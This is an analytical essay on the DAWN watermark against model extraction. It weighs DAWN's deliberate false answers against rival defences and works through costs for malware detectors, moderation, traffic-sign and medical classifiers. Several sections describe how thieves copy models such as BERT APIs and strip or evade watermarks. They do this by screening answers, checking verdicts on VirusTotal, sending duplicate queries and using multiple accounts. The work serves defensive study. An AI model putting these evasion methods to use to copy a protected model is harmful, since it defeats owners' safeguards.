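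False answers at DAWN's rates would hardly hinder this attacker. Szyller and colleagues measured the surrogates' accuracy but not their fidelity, so their results give no direct evidence of this. But *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* shows how much fidelity a thief loses even without a watermark. The copied sentiment classifier agreed with its victim on 94.9% of test inputs. On true-or-false questions, agreement was 72.5%, rising to 84.7% when the thief sent fifty times as many queries. One false answer in a thousand is small compared with these gaps.

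The watermark also gives the owner no way to catch this attacker. The surrogate has learned the false answers, but the judge cannot query it because it has no public address. The attacker eventually sends the original service an input designed to fool it, and that input contains no watermark. Boenisch expects that a copy used secretly, with no outside interaction, will probably stay undiscovered.

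### Does the prospect of proof deter thieves?

Szyller and colleagues present DAWN as a way to deter theft, and the best argument for it is that it can do this without catching every thief. A company that sells a stolen model has customers, a reputation and money to lose, and its product has to accept queries. A company that knows a copy would probably carry a watermark linked to its account may decide not to steal the model.

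Copying a model costs too little to deter theft, so any deterrent has to come from the risk of punishment. Using Google's published rates, the BERT researchers estimated that the queries for copying a sentiment classifier would cost $62, and that their most expensive attack, with 471,350 queries, would cost $516. If, for illustration, the owner has an independent 70% chance of succeeding at each of the four steps above, the thief faces a 24% chance of punishment. The penalty would then have to be more than four times the expected profit to make the theft unprofitable on average.

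Deterrence also requires thieves to know about the watermark, and this knowledge can help them evade it. Boenisch doubts that knowing a watermark exists makes thieves more careful, but she notes that a thief who discovers one can adapt the stolen model to avoid verification. The BERT researchers found that watermarking worked against naive thieves but failed against those who adapted to it. A published watermark may therefore discourage mainly the thieves whom the judge would have caught anyway.

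It is plausible that watermarks deter extraction, but there is no evidence that they do. Good evidence would be a fall in extraction attempts after a provider announced a watermark, or at least a dispute that a watermark had settled. The DAWN experiments provide neither, because they test whether a judge could recognise a copy, not whether that prospect changes anyone's behaviour. Neither Szyller and colleagues nor Boenisch cites a court case or commercial dispute decided by a model watermark. There may still have been some, since both works are several years old and parties may settle such disputes privately. But Liu and colleagues knew of no timestamped model in 2023, so DAWN's full protocol is unlikely to have decided a real dispute by then.

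### Changing the answers to spoil the copy

Other defences also alter their answers, but to make the surrogate inaccurate. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) divides them into those that preserve the service's accuracy and those that give up some of it.

The first group changes the probabilities but not the winning class, or returns only the class. This doesn't affect an honest client who needs only the class, but it also does little to hinder the thief. When the BERT researchers withheld the probabilities, the accuracy of the copied sentiment classifier fell from 91.4% to 91.3%, and that of the copied true-or-false model fell from 66.8% to 66.0%.

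**Prediction poisoning**, by Orekondy and colleagues, accepts some loss of accuracy to do more damage. During training, each example pushes the surrogate's weights in a certain direction, called the gradient. The owner looks for a false answer that would push the weights in a direction as far as possible from the one the true answer would give, and mixes the two. Kariyappa and Qureshi give the formula

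y′ = (1 − α)·f(x) + α·η,

where f(x) is the victim model's list of probabilities for the input x, η is the poisonous list and α is the strength of the poison, between 0 and 1.

Suppose that f(x) assigns 0.70 to coat, 0.20 to shirt and 0.10 to dress, and that η assigns all its probability to dress. With α = 0.3, the client receives 0.49, 0.14 and 0.37. Coat still has the highest probability, so the watermark doesn't affect a thief who uses only the top class. With α = 0.5, the client receives 0.35, 0.10 and 0.55, so both the thief and the honest client get the wrong answer. The top class changes from coat to dress at α = 0.375.

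In both cases coat remains 3.5 times as likely as shirt. Kariyappa and Qureshi criticise prediction poisoning for this kind of leakage, because the altered answer stays correlated with the true one, which a thief can exploit. They also object that it alters answers for all inputs indiscriminately, and that its gradient calculations increase the computation per query by several orders of magnitude.

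Adaptive misinformation is a defence that tries to give false answers mainly to the thief. It relies on the observation that thieves without access to relevant data send out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those the victim model was trained on.

1. The owner trains the victim model to be confident on normal inputs and to spread its probabilities evenly over all classes on a collection of unrelated ones.
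2. For each query, the system compares the largest probability with a threshold. A high value suggests a normal input, and a low one suggests a thief.
3. The client receives the victim model's answer for normal inputs. For suspicious ones, the system shifts to the answer of a second network, the misinformation model.

The owner trains the misinformation model to give the correct class almost no probability. The penalty on each training example is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives the correct class. At p = 0.9 the penalty is 2.30, and at p = 0.01 it is 0.01. The owner wants the model's answers to be unrelated to the victim model's, so that the thief can't work out the true prediction from them.

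Kariyappa and Qureshi report that this defence lowered the surrogate's accuracy by up to 40%, and accuracy for honest clients by less than 0.5%. On a task with 17 kinds of flowers, the thief's copy was 14.3% accurate, compared with 63.6% under prediction poisoning. The protected service was about 91% accurate under both defences. Kariyappa and Qureshi's defence needs less than twice the computation of an unprotected model. These figures come from the method's inventors, who were comparing it with a rival, but the gap is large.

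Adaptive misinformation does little harm to honest clients only if their inputs resemble the training data. In their analysis of queries, Kariyappa and Qureshi represent honest clients with held-out test images from the same collection as the training data. A real client may have an unusual camera, or a kind of input that appeared after the owner trained the model. The system treats that client as a thief and returns mostly false answers. DAWN instead spreads a small number of false answers across all clients.

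The accuracy figure can also understate how many answers change. Suppose that 2% of honest queries fall below the threshold and that the victim model would have got a quarter of them right. Accuracy then falls by at most half a percentage point, although 2% of the answers have changed. Without the defence, the client would have seen a low probability and known to be careful, but a confident false answer would remove that warning.

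| Defence | Answers it changes | Cost to honest clients | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN | A small random share | A few wrong answers for everyone | The copy still works |
| Altered or hidden probabilities | All, except for the winning class | Less information about certainty | The thief trains on the class alone |
| Prediction poisoning | All, to some degree | Lower accuracy and slower service | The altered answers still reveal something of the true ones |
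| Adaptive misinformation | Those for unusual inputs | Mostly false answers for clients with unusual data | A thief with relevant data gets true answers |

Later defences have tried to reduce these drawbacks. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) criticises existing methods for heavy computation and poor trade-offs, and proposes building the protection into the victim model's own parameters. It also describes a defence using several models trained to disagree on out-of-distribution inputs, so a thief who sends them gets no consistent function to copy. Wang and Luan cite research from 2025 in which a backdoor planted in a model made later extraction less effective. They present this as an interaction between two attacks, but an owner might be able to use it deliberately.

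Thieves have general ways around most of these defences. Repeating queries works against a service that adds fresh random noise to each answer, though DAWN's keyed hash prevents this. Oliynyk and colleagues describe one such attack on a defence that adds noise near the boundary between classes. The attackers sent duplicate queries and used the differing answers to set up equations whose solution approximated the model's true outputs. If the service looks for suspicious patterns in an account's queries, the thief can use several accounts or send unrelated natural inputs.

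Defences that single out unusual inputs fail when the thief can send ordinary ones. Kariyappa and Qureshi assume a thief who lacks relevant data, but Jagielski and colleagues consider it natural for a thief to have plenty of unlabelled data, since the thief may want the model in order to label it. They used part of a public collection of 1.3 million images to attack a classifier trained on a billion proprietary ones. Such a thief's queries can look much like an honest client's, so the system would return its real predictions for most of them.

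Boenisch suggests combining watermarks with active defences of this kind. That could help against a thief who has poor data and sells the copy, but it would do little against one who has good data and keeps the copy private, because the service would answer most of the thief's queries truthfully and no judge would test the copy.

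## What do deliberate errors do in a malware detector?

A malware detector classifies files as harmful or harmless. When a vendor runs one as an online service, a mail server or an employee's laptop sends in a file and then blocks or opens it according to the verdict. A vendor that protected the service with DAWN would deliberately reverse a small share of these verdicts.

### The objection

DAWN's four designers and their co-authors wrote in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), a study of the KnockOff attack, that false predictions "may be unacceptable in certain deployments, e.g. malware detection", and that an owner may therefore need an accurate way to detect extraction before using a watermark. In *DynaMarks* (2022), Chakraborty, Xing and colleagues repeated the objection and extended it to cancer diagnosis. Their own watermark changes the probabilities that clients receive and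 is designed to preserve the model's accuracy, but it cannot work if clients see only "harmful" or "harmless".

Each paper gives the objection only a sentence or two. Written out in full, it has four premises.

1. DAWN gives false answers to all clients at the same rate, because it doesn't distinguish thieves from honest clients.
2. In a malware detector, every false answer either passes a harmful file or blocks a harmless one, and both can do serious damage.
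3. Clients act on single verdicts, often automatically, and can't tell which ones are false.
4. The false answers protect the vendor's property and do nothing for the client who suffers the damage.

It follows that a vendor shouldn't watermark a malware detector in this way unless it can keep the false answers away from honest clients.

Szyller and colleagues state the first premise themselves, and the third follows from their design, since a false answer comes with the same confidence as a true one. A vendor could dispute the fourth by arguing that clients benefit indirectly when copying is less profitable, because the vendor can afford to keep improving the detector. That benefit is uncertain, as the watermark doesn't prevent copying. Most of the disagreement is about the second premise, which depends on how bad the errors are and how many DAWN adds.

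### Malware passed as clean and clean files blocked

A false positive is a harmless item that the detector flags as harmful. iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* (2026) reports that in May 2026, an update to Microsoft's antivirus program Defender made it classify two root certificates from the company DigiCert as a "severe" trojan and quarantine them. A computer uses root certificates to decide whose digital signatures to trust, so without them it may reject legitimate websites and programs. Some users thought that malware had infected their computers. A later update restored the certificates.

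Defender has also raised false alarms about web links, including links to Google's search engine (TechSpot, *Microsoft Defender briefly decided Google Search was malware*).

A false negative is a harmful item that the detector passes as harmless. The events that may have led to the certificate error show how much damage a single malicious file can do. According to iTnews, someone sent a DigiCert employee malware in a ZIP archive disguised as a customer's screenshot. The attacker stole initialisation codes that were used to obtain 60 code-signing certificates, some of which were used to sign other malware. iTnews does not report whether an antivirus product had scanned the archive and passed it, so this may not have been a false negative.

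Clients complain about false positives because their programs stop working, but they don't know when a malicious file has passed as safe. A vendor using DAWN could therefore correct the false positives that clients report, but it can't rely on them to report false negatives. A thief could also use the reporting process to find out which verdicts were wrong.

### What happens to a million files

Suppose that clients submit a million different files, 1% of them malicious, and that the detector catches 95% of the malware and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean files. Suppose also that DAWN reverses 0.43% of the verdicts, the highest rate that Szyller and colleagues calculated for their six models.

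Without the watermark, the detector flags 9,500 of the 10,000 malicious files and 990 of the 990,000 clean ones. The DAWN watermark reverses the verdict on about 4,250 of the 989,010 clean files that the detector would have passed. It also corrects about four of the 990 false alarms.

| | Without DAWN | With DAWN at 0.43% |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files flagged | 9,500 | about 9,460 |
| Malicious files passed | 500 | about 540 |
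| Clean files flagged | 990 | about 5,240 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 90.6% | 64.4% |
| Accuracy over all files | 99.85% | 99.42% |

False alarms increase more than fivefold, while missed malware increases by about 8%. DAWN chooses files without regard to their class, and 99 out of 100 are clean, so nearly all the deliberate errors are false alarms. If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, the extra ones add about 700 hours of work.

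Szyller and colleagues measure the harm to honest clients as lost accuracy, calculated as r_w multiplied by the victim model's accuracy. By that measure, the malware detector loses 0.43 percentage points. They call losses below half a point negligible, which may be reasonable for a classifier of everyday objects. In the malware detector, however, this loss raises the share of alarms that are false from less than a tenth to more than a third.

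The 0.43% rate comes from a ten-class model and an attack with 25,600 queries. A two-class model needs 152 triggers if it tolerates 10% errors on them, which is 0.59% of 25,600 queries. At that rate, only 58% of alarms would be real. If an attack needed at least 100,000 queries, the rate would fall to 0.15% and 79% of alarms would be real.

The result also depends on the detector and the files, as the next table shows. The detector still catches 95% of the malware in every row, and DAWN reverses 0.43% of the verdicts.

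| Malicious share of files | Clean files wrongly flagged by the detector | Real alarms without DAWN | Real alarms with DAWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 99.1% | 95.2% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 99.0% | 68.5% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 90.6% | 64.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 49.0% | 40.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 48.7% | 15.2% |

DAWN does relatively little harm to a detector that already raises many false alarms. The research model in *Best-Effort Adversarial Approximation of Black-Box Malware Classifiers* (Ali and Eshete, 2020) was 97.8% accurate. If such a model erred on 2.2% of clean files and 2.2% of malicious ones, and 1% of files were malicious, only 31% of its alarms would be real. DAWN would lower this to 27%. But few clients would accept a detector like that. *Breaking the Black Box* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) names high false-positive rates as a common obstacle to using machine-learning detectors in practice.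 A vendor that has worked hard to reduce its false alarms therefore loses the most from adding deliberate ones.

### Errors that last and spread

The million-file calculation assumes that errors are independent, but DAWN's keyed hash gives the same file the same verdict every time, whoever submits it. If 100,000 computers have the same clean program, independent errors at a rate of 0.43% would block it on about 430 of them. DAWN would block it on all of them or none. The average is the same, but a vendor can deal with 430 scattered complaints much more easily than with a failure on every computer at once.

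On a computer with 5,000 program files, DAWN would misjudge about 21, and scanning them again would give the same verdicts. It would be expected to misjudge about four of the world's thousand most common clean programs, with only a 1.3% chance of misjudging none. According to iTnews, several backup products could no longer open their disk images after Microsoft added vulnerable versions of a widely used driver to a blocklist in April 2026. Microsoft had a security reason for the block, but a vendor using DAWN would have no such reason for its deliberate errors.

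Ordinary detector errors can be just as widespread, as the DigiCert case shows, but the vendor wants to find and fix them. A vendor using DAWN has a reason to leave the deliberate errors in place, because they are its evidence that a model was stolen.

DAWN's mapping function treats similar inputs alike, so it extends an error on one file to similar files. If the detector wrongly blocks a program, it may also block a slightly changed version that the software company releases later. If it wrongly labels a malicious file harmless, close variants of that file may also pass. The tests on handwritten digits don't show how far an error would spread among program files. The vendor can't just leave the function out, because it hides the false answers from thieves.

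Malware authors can also exploit the false verdicts. If an author submits many versions of a program, each version for which DAWN makes a new decision has a 0.43% chance of being falsely labelled harmless. The author needs 233 such versions on average to get one false "harmless" verdict, and has an 88% chance of getting at least one in 500. The mapping function gives close variants the same decision, so successes are rarer but each one covers more variants.

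The detector in the example already misses 5% of malware, so malware writers can get some programs past it without DAWN. Those misses are probably mostly programs unlike anything in the training data, whereas DAWN gives even the most familiar malware a chance of getting through. The vendor can reduce the 5% by training a better detector, but the deliberate errors would remain even if the detector were otherwise perfect.

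### How closely thieves can copy a detector

The vendor's reason for accepting these costs is that thieves can copy malware detectors, and several experiments support this.

Ali and Eshete copied two research models that classify Windows programs, using only the models' verdicts of "harmful" or "harmless". They used separate files to train each original, train its copy and compare the two. One original was a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, and the other was the 97.8% accurate model, built from decision trees. The copies were 92% and 91% accurate, and each agreed with its original on about 90% of files.

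Yang and colleagues trained a separate model to copy the verdicts of each of 11 commercial antivirus products. They trained each model on about 200,000 files and tested it on another 40,000, half of them malicious. The models agreed with the products on 97.43% of files on average. Over seven months, while the products changed, agreement fell by only 1.59%.

These numbers show that the threat is real, but not that DAWN would counter it. Szyller and colleagues tested their watermark only on image classifiers, so it's unclear how well a copied malware detector would memorise false verdicts. DAWN also needs access to the queries, and as Chakraborty and colleagues point out, it doesn't work when the model runs on a device outside the owner's control. An antivirus program that scans files on the client's own computer can't record them as triggers unless it sends them to the vendor. And an attacker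 who copies a detector to test malware against it has good reason to keep the copy private, where no judge can query it.

### Checking the verdicts elsewhere

DAWN assumes that the thief has no prior expectation of the right answer. But a thief can often get one for a file, for example from VirusTotal, a public service that scans submitted files with many antivirus products and reports their results. Ali and Eshete mention VirusTotal as a source of true labels.

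Suppose a thief can check all the verdicts from the million-file example against perfect labels. About 5,780 verdicts would be wrong, about 4,290 of them deliberately. The thief could discard all 5,780 files, which are less than 0.6% of the data. The only triggers left would be the six or so files where DAWN reversed the detector's mistake and so returned the correct verdict, and these are useless as evidence.

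The thief doesn't need to check every file. Suppose 25,600 queries have produced 152 triggers, and the thief screens each half of the answers with a rough copy trained on the other half. If each copy agrees with the original on 90% of files it hasn't seen, the screening flags about 2,700 answers, which should include about 137 of the triggers. The thief looks up only those 2,700 files and corrects or discards the false verdicts. The remaining 15 triggers are a tenth of the recorded set, far short of the 90% that the judge would require.

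Ali and Eshete considered discarding all the files on which their target was wrong, but rejected the idea because it would be the same as training without querying the target. They kept the mistakes because they wanted the closest possible copy, and a thief who did the same would copy the watermark too. Someone who can get reliable labels for everything from VirusTotal has little need for the target's verdicts. The target is most useful to a thief for new files that other products haven't judged yet, and for those files it is more plausible to assume that the thief has no prior expectation of the label.

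Honest clients can also get a second opinion on a flagged file, which limits the damage from false positives. But the detector is much less useful if clients have to confirm every alarm elsewhere.

### Comparing the rate with the detector's own errors

For missed malware, DAWN's 0.43% is a small addition to the mistakes any detector makes. The detector in the example already misses 5%, and DAWN raises this to 5.4%.

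The reply doesn't hold for false alarms. Vendors set a detector's threshold so that it flags very few clean files, because most files are clean. DAWN's rate of deliberate errors, 0.43%, is more than four times the detector's own false-positive rate of 0.1%. A total that combines false alarms with missed malware hides this difference.

To keep the extra false alarms to a tenth of the existing ones, the vendor would have to lower r_w to about 0.01%. A thief would then collect 152 triggers only after about 1.5 million queries. Ali and Eshete, and Yang and colleagues, made their copies with far fewer files, so the vendor would be unable to prove theft by the thieves most likely to succeed.

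### Falsifying in one direction only

The vendor could limit its deliberate errors to the kind it considers less harmful, either false alarms or missed malware. Suppose it needs 152 triggers from a thief who sends 25,600 files, half of them malicious, as in the test by Yang and colleagues. Whichever kind it chooses, the vendor has about 12,800 verdicts to work with and must reverse about 1.19% of them.

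If DAWN only turned "harmless" into "harmful", it would let no additional malware through. But for the ordinary clients in the million-file example, it would block about 11,740 more clean files, and only 43% of alarms would be real. Both figures are worse than if DAWN reversed verdicts in both directions 0.59% of the time.

If DAWN only turned "harmful" into "harmless", the number of false alarms would fall slightly. About 113 more malicious files per million would pass, in addition to the 500 that the detector misses anyway. This option produces by far the fewest errors. However, the vendor would knowingly release about one in 84 of the malicious files it has recognised, which would be hard to explain to a client whose network one of them infected. Malware authors would also have twice the chance, per version, of getting through because of a deliberate error that they have at 0.59%.

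Both variants weaken the watermark. If all the recorded answers are "harmless", a suspect model that answers "harmless" to everything matches the whole trigger set. The calculation that assumes an innocent model guesses each trigger with probability 1/2 then no longer protects against false accusations. The judge would also need control files, such as malware for which DAWN did not change the prediction, to confirm that the suspect model usually recognises malware.

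A thief who knows which kind of verdict can be false also has fewer verdicts to check. Suppose only "harmful" verdicts can be false and 1% of the thief's files are malicious. Among 25,600 answers, the detector would raise about 270 alarms of its own, some 25 of them on clean files, and DAWN would add about 300 deliberate ones. The thief could remove the entire mark by checking these 570 files, about 2% of the total. If only "harmless" verdicts could be false, the same thief would receive almost no mark, because changing 1.19% of about 270 alarms yields only three triggers.

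### Exempting known files

The vendor could also exempt files it already knows, such as parts of the operating system, popular programs and catalogued malware. This would prevent the worst failures, such as a common program that stops working everywhere at once.

Exempting known files from the false answers can weaken the watermark, because thieves use known files too. Yang and colleagues took their clean samples from widely used commercial software and Windows itself, and most of their malware from public research collections. With that exemption, a thief who trained on the same material would receive few or no false answers. Exempting only the known clean files would still remove about half of this thief's triggers and leave a watermark made up mostly of malware labelled harmless.

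To restore the proof, the vendor would have to falsify more of the remaining verdicts. If a tenth of the thief's files are unknown to the vendor, the rate of false verdicts on unknown files has to rise tenfold, from 0.59% to 5.9%. Clients depend on the detector most for these files, because nobody else has judged them. Small software companies and firms that write their own programs would see many more false alarms than clients who use only well-known products.

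Other parts of an antivirus product can overrule the classifier's deliberate errors. Yang and colleagues note that commercial products combine several sources, including signatures, online intelligence and monitoring of a program's behaviour. These may catch a malicious file that the watermarked classifier deliberately passed. This makes the client safer, but if the thief also receives the corrected verdict, the file no longer works as a trigger.

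### Falsifying only for suspected thieves

*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* proposes detecting extraction first, with a classifier trained to tell a thief's queries from ordinary ones. The classifier relies on the KnockOff thief sending photographs unrelated to the model's task. It classifies each query separately, so spreading the queries over several accounts doesn't help the thief. DAWN could then falsify answers only among the flagged queries.

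If the classifier catches only part of the thief's queries, the vendor must raise the rate of false predictions on flagged queries to collect enough triggers. Honest clients therefore face a rate of r_w × f/c, where f is the share of their queries that the classifier wrongly flags and c is the share of the thief's queries that it catches. The table shows this rate for the malware example at an r_w of 0.43%, using detection rates that were all measured on image classifiers facing a thief who uses ImageNet photographs. The last row assumes a classifier that does no better than chance.

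| Task of the victim model | Thief's queries caught | Honest queries wrongly flagged | False answers to honest clients | Real alarms in the malware example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 99% | 1% | 0.004% | 90.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 4% | 0.018% | 89.1% |
| Birds | 93% | 7% | 0.032% | 87.9% |
| Everyday objects | 63% | 44% | 0.30% | 70.5% |
| Detection at chance level | 50% | 50% | 0.43% | 64.4% |

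With good detection, this reply is much better than the others, because honest clients would see almost no deliberate errors and the thief would still receive enough triggers. It matters that DAWN still falsifies only a small share of the flagged queries. If the vendor falsified all of them, as some defences do, wrongly flagging even 1% of files would produce 10,000 false answers per million, more than twice as many as DAWN gives without any detection.

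Like adaptive misinformation, this defence works only when the thief's queries look unusual. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* predicts that detection will fall to chance level against a thief whose data resemble the victim model's training data. A thief copying a malware detector submits programs, just as ordinary users do, and public collections contain hundreds of thousands of suitable ones.

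The mix of files might still reveal a thief, since half of Yang and colleagues' files were malicious, while perhaps 1% of an ordinary company's would be. Hiding 12,800 malicious files at that rate would take nearly 1.3 million clean ones, which is expensive if the thief pays by the query. But security analysts and companies that investigate attacks also submit large amounts of malware, so they would look like thieves and receive the false answers, although they may need correct verdicts most.

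Methods that study a client's whole history have similar problems. Oliynyk and colleagues describe a monitor called SEAT, which blocks a user after too many queries that closely resemble earlier ones. A software company that checks each new version of its program before release would send such queries. If the defender falsified answers by account instead of by file, a thief could also compare them with the verdicts given to a second account that has aroused no suspicion.

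## Which other services can bear deliberate errors?

Malware detection is a hard case for DAWN because computers act on the verdicts automatically and attackers benefit from the mistakes. Many other classifiers are used for less dangerous tasks. To decide which of them could run DAWN responsibly, an owner needs a better measure of harm than the one in the DAWN paper.

### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

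Szyller and colleagues require the service to be about as accurate with DAWN as without it. They calculate a loss of 0.03 to 0.5 percentage points, which they call negligible. For two of their six models, the rounded accuracy is the same with and without DAWN, at 98.1% for the large traffic-sign classifier and 74.4% for the classifier of everyday objects.

Accuracy gives every error the same weight, but the cost of a false answer depends on the input. A better measure is the expected harm per query,

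H = r_w · Σ pᵢ · hᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of queries that belong to class i and hᵢ is the average cost of a false answer to one of them. Suppose that 2% of the signs a service sees are stop signs, and that misreading one costs a thousand times as much as misreading any other sign. The sum is then 0.02 × 1,000 + 0.98 × 1 = 20.98. Stop signs account for 95% of the expected harm but only 2% of the lost accuracy.

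Deliberate errors also fall on different inputs from the model's own errors. A classifier mostly fails on blurred or unusual inputs, often with low confidence, so a careful client has a person check the uncertain answers and acts automatically on the rest. DAWN keeps the victim model's confidence when it changes the label, so its false answers can escape this check. Suppose that 0.1% of the confident answers are already wrong. If DAWN adds deliberate errors at its rate of 0.109% for the large CIFAR-10 classifier, the error rate among these unchecked answers roughly doubles to 0.21%, while overall accuracy falls by about 0.1 percentage points.

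The expected harm is an average and does not limit the worst case. The keyed hash picks the false label, so a stop sign is as likely to be mislabelled "priority road" as "no parking".

### Five questions about a service

The following questions get closer to what matters.

1. **How bad is the worst single false answer?** If it is trivial, the other questions hardly matter.
2. **Does someone check the answer before acting on it?** The check has to come from outside the service, because DAWN gives the same false answer to a repeated query. It also has to cover both directions. Many organisations review alarms and never look at the items that the classifier passed.
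3. **Can the client undo the damage?** This depends partly on how soon anyone would notice it.
4. **Who is harmed?** A client can weigh the errors against the price of the service. A patient or a pedestrian has no say in the contract.
5. **Does an opponent gain from a false answer?** Someone who wants one can submit variants until it arrives, as a malware author can with a watermarked detector.

The table applies them to typical uses. The entries are judgements, and a particular deployment could differ.

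| Service | Worst false answer | Independent check | Can it be undone? | Who is harmed | Does an opponent gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo tagging, recommendation | A silly label or suggestion | The user sees it | Yes | The user | Hardly |
| Content moderation | A threat or abusive image stays online | Mostly of removed posts | Only the removals | Users and people depicted | Yes |
| Fraud screening | A large fraudulent payment goes through | Mostly of blocked payments | Often, with money | Banks, shops, cardholders | Yes |
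| Traffic-sign recognition | A car drives past a stop sign | The driver, if attentive | Not after a crash | Passengers and other road users | Rarely |
| Medical imaging | A patient's cancer goes untreated | A doctor, if one reads every image | Often not | The patient | Rarely |

Whether a service can bear deliberate errors depends on its use as well as its model. A wrong label is harmless when a photo tagger sorts holiday pictures, but it could endanger a blind person who uses the same tagger to identify medicine bottles. The owner of a general prediction API often doesn't know what clients do with the predictions, so it would need to restrict how clients use them by contract.

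### Photo tagging and recommendation

Services that label everyday photographs can bear deliberate errors most easily. DAWN needs to falsify 0.027% of the predictions from a classifier of everyday objects. A user with 10,000 photographs would receive about three deliberately false labels, on top of roughly 2,560 ordinary mistakes, and would probably never notice. The main danger is a label that insults a person in the picture. The owner can exclude such labels when choosing false ones, which barely weakens the proof of ownership.

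Deliberate errors may do even less harm in recommendation services. DAWN shuffles only the classes with the highest probabilities, so a film recommender would show a user's likely favourites in an odd order. Szyller and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and it is unclear whether a stolen recommender would memorise a few shuffled lists.

### Content moderation and fraud screening

Suppose a platform checks ten million posts a day, 0.5% of them break its rules, and DAWN reverses 0.1% of the decisions. Ignoring the classifier's own errors, the platform would remove about 9,950 acceptable posts a day and leave up 50 that break the rules. Users whose posts are removed can appeal and have them restored within hours. Nobody appeals against a post that stays up, so the platform learns of these 50 only after people have seen them.

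The owner could give false answers only about spam, not about threats or abusive images, so that the worst deliberate error would be a nuisance. But a thief who wants only to recognise threats could discard the answers about spam and train an unmarked copy on the rest.

In fraud screening, most of the damage from false predictions is financial, and the vendor could limit it by falsifying only verdicts on payments below, say, €50. For a two-class model, 152 triggers in 100,000 queries is a rate of about 0.15%, so about one in 660 small fraudulent payments that the model had recognised would go through. Each would cost at most €50, or about 8 cents averaged over all recognised attempts, which the vendor could afford to refund. But the vendor would also decline about one in 660 honest small payments, which is awkward for a customer with only one card. A model thief who discovers the limit could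 submit only larger payments and receive no false answers.

### Traffic signs

At DAWN's rate of 0.047% for the large traffic-sign model, a car that passes 100 signs a day would receive a deliberately false prediction about every three weeks. At the small model's rate of 0.184%, it would receive one every five or six days. These are few compared with the roughly two signs a day that a model with 98.1% accuracy already misreads, but they would include clean, well-lit signs that the car would otherwise read reliably.

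A moving car would normally run the model on board, where DAWN has no queries to intercept. A company that makes road maps is a more plausible client, since it can send its photographs to an online service. It usually has several pictures of each sign. If it takes a majority vote over three clearly different photographs, a deliberate error reaches the map only when at least two receive false answers. If 0.047% of answers are false, this happens at most once in about 1.5 million signs. Consecutive video frames don't give this protection, because DAWN's mapping function treats near-identical images alike.

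A thief with several photographs of each sign can take the same vote and remove the false labels. Many checks that protect honest clients also help thieves remove false labels.

The owner could also limit the damage by falsifying only answers about eight kinds of sign that matter little for safety, and always returning another of the eight. An innocent model's answers might also fall among these eight, so the probability of a chance match rises from 1/43 to 1/8. By the formula in the DAWN paper, the owner then needs 135 triggers instead of 47. If a quarter of a thief's 100,000 queries come back as one of these signs, the owner has to falsify 0.54% of those answers. Clients would get false answers on minor signs more than ten times as often, and none on the rest.

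### Medical imaging

Suppose a hospital screens 100,000 people, 500 of whom have a tumour. Its software detects 90% of the tumours and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy people. Because the software has two classes, DAWN needs to falsify 0.59% of predictions against a thief who sends 25,600 queries.

| | Without DAWN | With DAWN |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours missed | 50 | about 52 |
| Healthy people flagged | 4,975 | about 5,500 |
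| Accuracy | 94.98% | 94.44% |

The accuracy loss is close to what Szyller and colleagues call negligible, but it includes about three patients whose tumours the software detected but reported as absent.

A doctor who reads every image independently would catch many of these errors. This is the best case for DAWN in medicine, because the hospital has an expert to catch false answers and a thief may not. The hospital loses this protection if it uses the software to decide which images a doctor reads first, or whether a doctor reads them at all. The protection also weakens if doctors start to trust the software.

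Szyller and colleagues name medical imaging as a setting in which thieves could not remove the watermark. Privacy rules make the images hard to obtain, and a specialised model may give meaningless answers to random photographs, so a thief would have to rely on synthetic inputs. In their experiments, a thief using synthetic inputs could remove the watermark by a second extraction, but the copy lost much of its accuracy. None of the experiments used medical images.

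Scarce data protects the watermark by making a second extraction difficult, but it also makes the first copy poor. Most copies made mainly from synthetic inputs performed far worse than the originals, and a diagnostic product that much worse would hardly sell. A hospital group with its own archive could make a good copy, but it would also have enough images for the second extraction. DAWN therefore helps mainly against a thief with enough images for one good extraction but not two.

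False answers do little harm in photo tagging, but photographs are plentiful, so a thief can easily carry out the second extraction. The most suitable service would have rare data and harmless errors. A stamp dealer's classifier that hobby collectors use to sort old stamps might qualify.

### Does it help to tell the clients?

A vendor could publish the rate of false answers in its terms of service. This would alert thieves to the watermark, but nobody could tell which answers are false without the key. If the vendor published an exact rate, such as 0.109%, a thief could calculate how many triggers to expect in a given number of queries and stop before collecting enough for a proof. An upper limit, such as "fewer than one answer in 200", avoids this.

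Clients who know the rate of deliberate errors can arrange second opinions or choose another vendor. They still can't tell which answers are false, and their agreement doesn't cover the patients or road users who are harmed.

Letting clients opt out of the false answers would protect them better, but a thief who obtained an exempt account could copy the model without its watermark. For many services, the most sensible compromise is to exempt only clients whose identity and purpose the vendor has verified, such as hospitals, because the false answers would then mainly affect low-stakes uses. A verified phone number or credit card would not be enough. The vendor would need contracts and perhaps audits, and a dishonest employee of an exempt client could still copy the model without the watermark.

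If the vendor corrects its deliberate errors for every client a month later, a thief can wait and train on the corrected answers. A hospital can't wait that long to treat a patient. Late corrections suit clients who can revise their records, such as mapmakers and photo archives, but these clients need them least.

The vendor could instead correct an answer when a client disputes it, and limit each client to disputing 1% of its answers. In the malware example, a thief who screened 25,600 answers with a rough copy was left with about 2,700 suspicious ones, 137 of them triggers. The limit would allow this thief 256 disputes. If the thief chose them at random from the suspicious answers, they would uncover about 13 of the 152 triggers, and the judge's test allows 15 misses at e = 0.1. The mark would narrowly survive if the surrogate repeated nearly all the other triggers, though a thief who ranked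 the suspicious answers well would do better. An honest client could use the same right to clear up a surprising alarm, but it would not help with a false all-clear.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets accuracy and transparency requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 15*, published by the European Commission, these systems must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy", perform consistently, and be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies that may occur within them. Providers must declare the level of accuracy in the instructions for use.

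According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must state the accuracy users can expect and any known circumstances that may affect that accuracy or lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

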